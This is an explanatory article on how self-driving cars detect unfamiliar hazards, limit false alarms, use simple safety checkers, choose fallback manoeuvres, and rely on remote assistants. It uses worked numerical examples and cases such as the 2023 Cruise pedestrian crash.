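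A simple classifier shows why confidence is a poor warning sign. Suppose it measures wetness on a scale x, with dry roads clustered around 0 and wet roads around 10, and that training has produced the rule

P(wet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

The classifier then labels a damp road at x = 7 as wet with 98% confidence. It labels a flood at x = 30 as wet with a confidence that rounds to 100%, because confidence depends only on the distance from the boundary at 5, not on the distance from the training data. The probabilities of "wet" and "dry" must also add up to one, so the classifier cannot label a road as neither.

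Large networks that choose from a fixed list of categories have the same restriction. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which a lidar network labelled an armchair standing on a road as part of the road surface. This mistake is especially dangerous because a planner treats road surface as somewhere to drive.

A detector can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. It would easily catch the flood in the wetness example, but the damp road is harder. If the wet cluster has a standard deviation of 1.5, the damp road is two standard deviations from its centre. An alarm sensitive enough to catch it would also go off on nearly 5% of ordinary wet roads.

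### How well detectors find unknown objects

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 52 real driving scenes, recorded by day and night in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather. Of these, 33 contained objects outside the networks' 19 known categories, such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and fallen signs. The networks gave each lidar point a score for how likely it was to belong to an unknown object. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the unknown points, the best network, LIDO, also flagged 32.66% of the known ones.

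Unknown objects accounted for only about 300 points per scan in the test scenes. In a scan with 100,000 known points, LIDO would wrongly flag about 33,000 of them while finding about 290 unknown ones. Each flagged point also lost its normal label, which cut LIDO's score for recognising known categories from 40.99% to 22.98%. Combining cameras with lidar did not consistently help find unknown objects.

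*Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) describes LIDO, which learns a typical pattern of internal features for each known category during training, then flags points that match none of them well. On STU, a set of real road hazards recorded in clear daytime conditions, LIDO had a false-positive rate of 34.29% at a 95% detection rate. Its average precision, roughly the share of flagged points that really were unknown, averaged over different thresholds, was 14.99%.

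Li and colleagues report an average precision of 61.31% on the same test. Unlike LIDO, their network trains on artificial hazards. Software selects a patch of road in a lidar scan, raises part of it into a smooth lump and labels the lump as unknown. The result suggests that engineers can train a network to detect objects that nobody has listed. But the lump is a guess about what unknown hazards look like, and it is closer in shape to a solid object such as an armchair than to a hazard such as a flood.

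These error rates are for individual points, so they don't mean that a car would brake for a third of everything it sees. A car can group neighbouring points into objects and ignore any object that vanishes in the next scan. Yan and colleagues tested only single scans and plan to use information over time in later work.

### Familiar readings in an unfamiliar situation

Detecting novelty is useful only if novelty is a sign of danger. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether it is on VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images. It measured each monitor's AUROC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A monitor that scored how unusual the camera images were had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance.

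Monitors that used information about the planned path did better, but partly because the path indicates when the car is turning. Heading errors were common in turns and rare on straight roads, so predicting them from the driving command alone, such as "turn left", gave an AUROC of 0.795. A monitor can get that score without identifying which turns will go wrong.

A situation can also be dangerous when every object in it is familiar. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. In the other, a construction worker holds the pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A detector that checks the objects one at a time would find nothing new in either scene.

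In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) study a similar gap in sensor readings. They define unknown unknowns as situations, absent from development and testing, that change how a system behaves without making its readings look unusual. For example, oil on a dry road might halve the deceleration that a given brake pressure produces, although both readings stay within their normal ranges. Their method learns how the readings depend on each other and raises an alarm when that relationship changes. It outperformed earlier methods on eight benchmarks they built for this purpose and on six other real-world datasets.

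They also found that two common scoring practices make detectors look better than they are. One, called point adjustment, uses the correct answers to count missed detections as successes, so a detector that flags one second of a minute-long anomaly may get credit for the whole minute. The other is tuning the alarm threshold on the test data. With both practices, even untrained methods could match or beat the leading detectors. The existing detectors did much worse on the new benchmarks without these practices. A developer should therefore check how a published detection rate was calculated before relying on it in a car.

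### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a car meets one real surprise per million miles, as in Koopman's invented cases. Its monitor catches every surprise but also gives one false alarm per thousand miles. In a million miles there will be 1,001 alarms, and the share that are real is

1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

A fleet that drives four million miles a week would have about 4,000 false alarms and four real ones. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false ones by a factor of 1,000 without missing any more unanticipated failures.

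Even one false alarm per thousand miles is a demanding target. At 30 miles per hour, a thousand miles takes 120,000 seconds, so a monitor that makes one judgement per second can raise only one false alarm in 120,000 judgements. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) reports that its monitor caught 23.4% of anomalies with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 52.9% with a rate of 5%. The paper describes this as compatible with a strict false-alarm budget. But at one judgement per second, a 1% rate would mean a false alarm every 100 seconds. That might be tolerable if the car only saved a recording each time, but not if each alarm made the car stop.

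The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on how the car responds to them. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down. He then realised the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see and would have driven into. Slowing down delayed him by a few seconds and did not require him to know what was wrong.

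A car could respond to weak evidence in the same way. At 30 miles per hour, a million miles takes more than 33,000 hours. If the car had 1,000 false alarms over that distance and slowed for 30 seconds at each, it would drive slowly for about eight hours. If it stopped in its lane for two minutes each time, it would block traffic for 33 hours and risk a rear-end collision at every stop. Engineers can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

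Knowledge of earlier failures can also reduce false alarms. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) gave a monitor groups of failures that software had found in operating records, which helped it distinguish rare but harmless behaviour from unsafe situations. In a demonstration, the monitor detected that a scene resembled a known failure and handed control to a simple geometric planner, which prevented a collision. The groups work like fault classes used during driving, so they offer little help with an isolated type of failure.

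### Avoiding an object without naming it

A car can avoid an object without classifying it. Category-free obstacle detection estimates the shape of the road surface and treats anything that sticks up from it as an obstacle. One common method divides the space around the car into small cells and marks each one as occupied, free or unobserved. The planner then keeps the car out of occupied cells. An armchair in the road would count as an obstacle even if no network had a category for furniture.

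Engineers can combine this approach with a learned detector. *UNCOVER* (2024) describes a camera-based detector that has an extra category for unknown objects and learns from varied non-driving images. The system then checks each detection against a depth map, which gives the distance to each part of the scene, and discards likely false alarms, particularly nearby ones. For example, a dark stain might look like an object in the image, but the depth map would show that it is flat.

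A sensor's resolution limits how early it can detect a small object. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.35 degrees apart vertically, and the car again takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 45 miles per hour, the car needs 61 metres to stop. At that distance the beams are 37 centimetres apart, so a concrete block 20 centimetres high could lie entirely between two of them. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs only 29 metres. The beams are 18 centimetres apart at that distance, so at least one will hit the block. Driving more slowly gives the car a better chance of detecting an object in time, whatever the object is.

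Shape alone can also mislead. Harmless things can look like obstacles. Steam can return lidar pulses, and an ordinary ramp made Autoware stop. Hazards can also be hard to detect by shape, because floodwater is flat, an open manhole lies below the road surface, and a thin chain may return very few points. An occupied cell also doesn't show whether its contents are about to move, so without a category the planner would leave no more room for a sleeping dog than for a cardboard box.

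### A simple monitor for a complex driver

The doer/checker design, introduced earlier to limit the car's speed when debris covers a sensor, can also protect against causes of failure that nobody listed. In his 2018 slides, Koopman explains that engineers specify a safe region, such as a set of permitted speeds and distances. They make it smaller than the true safe region so that its boundary is simple enough to check. If the vehicle crosses that boundary for whatever reason, the checker triggers a safety response. Safety depends on the checker alone, so engineers must develop it to a much stricter standard than the doer, which drives the car.

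*EvoEye* (2026) names two common bases for such rules. One is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. The other is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Mobileye that includes a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's reaction time. During that time the car may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the car must stay at least 40 metres behind.

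The checker doesn't need the reason the vehicle ahead is braking, which could be a deer, a sinkhole or something nobody has ever reported. But the calculation assumes limits on what can happen. If the vehicle ahead hits a concrete block and stops almost instantly, the last term disappears and the car needs 65 metres. If oil on the road halves the car's own braking, it needs more than 95 metres. A mathematical proof that the checker implements the formula correctly would not reveal either problem.

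The checker also depends on receiving correct distances and speeds. If it shares a perception system with the doer, and that system misses a cyclist, the checker will approve a speed that is safe only on an empty road. A separate obstacle detector reduces the checker's dependence on the shared system, although debris can still block the sensors of both.

Another kind of monitor compares the outputs of different parts of the perception system. If the lidar detector reports an obstacle and the camera detector doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023) tested several versions of this monitor on Baidu's Apollo in a simulator. One version combines many such checks and finds the smallest set of faults that would explain their results. The monitors typically ran in less than five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they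 gave enough warning to stop the car before a crash.

This method works without a list of unusual objects, but it needs the failure to produce a disagreement. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss a pedestrian, comparing their outputs will raise no alarm. Looking for the smallest set of faults can also mislead engineers when one event has damaged several modules.

Learned monitors can detect patterns that engineers would struggle to write as rules. According to *EvoEye*, most of them observe individual components and so miss failures that arise from interactions between modules. *EvoEye* uses signals from several modules, and it searches for scenarios that the current version of its monitor fails to detect and trains the monitor on them. But a learned monitor can be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs too, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous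 Systems* (2025) reviews both how to assure the safety of the detectors and how to use them in a safety case.

Any monitor has to work quickly. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car that overlooks a hazard while travelling faster than 15 metres per second between intersections. In the model, the car either detects the hazard late or crashes after an average of 0.8 seconds. At 15 metres per second, it covers 12 metres in that time. Popov and colleagues note that no existing safety concept guarantees freedom from accidents.

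### When stopping or pulling over does harm

A car that cannot safely continue its trip is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might stop in its lane, pull over, or leave a freeway and park. Each option has dangers. Another driver may run into a car that stops in a freeway lane, and a car that pulls over may cross the path of a cyclist. In the Atlanta floods, a Waymo tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded car park.

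A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how badly a car can handle a failure nobody anticipated. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over out of traffic. As the car pulled over, it dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

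The car had detected a collision and had a procedure for it. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor scrape because it clears the lane, but the car chose that procedure based on an incorrect assessment of the crash. Engineers need a fallback that remains safe when perception has failed, since that failure may be why the car needs the fallback.

A simple comparison shows how a car could choose under uncertainty. Suppose that staying put causes an expected harm of h, mainly from blocking traffic, and that pulling over causes a harm of H if somebody is under the car and none otherwise. If q is the probability that somebody is there, the car should stay put when

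qH > h

If H is 10,000 times h, the car should stay where it is unless the chance that somebody is underneath is below one in 10,000. A car that has hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate her could not justify a probability that low. It should therefore stay where it is as long as it cannot rule out that she is underneath, even if it cannot establish where she is.

Staying put can also be wrong. A car on a railway crossing or in rising water has to move, and a stopped car may block an ambulance. No single manoeuvre is safe in every situation, which is one reason companies rely on people to help.

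### What remote assistants need

Koopman considers current robotaxis a hybrid of computer and human driver, and doubts that they are viable for general use without remote assistants. In his view, four conditions determine whether the hybrid is safe:

- The car has to know when to ask for help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, which may require reviewing what happened before the request.
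- The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve the problem.
- The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, because the car may have no way to correct them.

The first condition may not hold if the car is overconfident. Motional's *Smart Choices* explains that its robotaxis can contact a trained person whenever they are uncertain how to proceed. But a car that confidently labels an armchair as road registers no uncertainty, so it does not contact anyone.

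The Cruise crash shows why an assistant may need to see earlier events. An assistant watching only the live view after the car had stopped might have seen no pedestrian. Koopman suggests that assistants may have to find out whether something is under the tyres, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex situation, far more than the 0.8 seconds in Popov and colleagues' model. Remote assistance can therefore help decide what a stationary car should do next, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent crash. Even when there is enough time, the company may prohibit the assistant from moving the car remotely.

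Remote assistants' mistakes also matter. In January 2026, an assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes the incident as triggered by the remote assistant.

Companies and their critics disagree about how much responsibility remote assistants have. Yoshida reports in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that remote staff only give the car "an input" and that the car always stays in charge of driving. The newsletter Changing Lanes likewise compares the work to air traffic control, because the car evaluates the advice before deciding whether to act on it. Koopman replies in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that deciding whether a light is red, or whether the car may pass a stopped school bus, is part of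 driving.

Koopman's position fits the safety evidence better. The car can protect people by rejecting bad advice only when it has better information than the assistant, and it usually asks for help because it doesn't, as in Austin, where it acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

Some companies give remote staff more control. Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use operators who can drive the vehicles remotely. Remote driving could free a car whose software cannot plan a way out, but the operator then depends more on a fast, reliable connection.

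### Three hundred calls at once

A company can meet all four conditions for one car and still fail when many cars need help together. Suppose 300 cars call at once and 40 assistants take two minutes to deal with each call. The assistants need eight rounds, since 300/40 = 7.5, so they clear the last car after

8 × 2 = 16 minutes

The average car waits about six and a half minutes before anybody answers. The company would need 150 assistants to clear every car within four minutes.

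On an ordinary day, the same 40 assistants might seem too many. They can handle 20 calls a minute, so if the fleet makes only ten, half of them are idle. A company that cuts its staff to match normal demand saves money but has longer delays in an emergency.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that each call is simple and that no new ones arrive. If the emergency makes each call last five minutes, clearing the last car takes 40 minutes. If calls still take two minutes each but another 25 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five cars a minute until demand falls. Stranded cars can also cause more calls by blocking other robotaxis.

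After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman urged companies to plan for surges like this one, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet experienced. A company could add staff, or let an assistant answer the same question for many cars at once, for example by confirming that every traffic light in a district has lost power. That could clear hundreds of cars in a few minutes, but a wrong answer would also reach all of them. Neither measure helps if the phone network fails, so each car also needs somewhere to wait without blocking the road.
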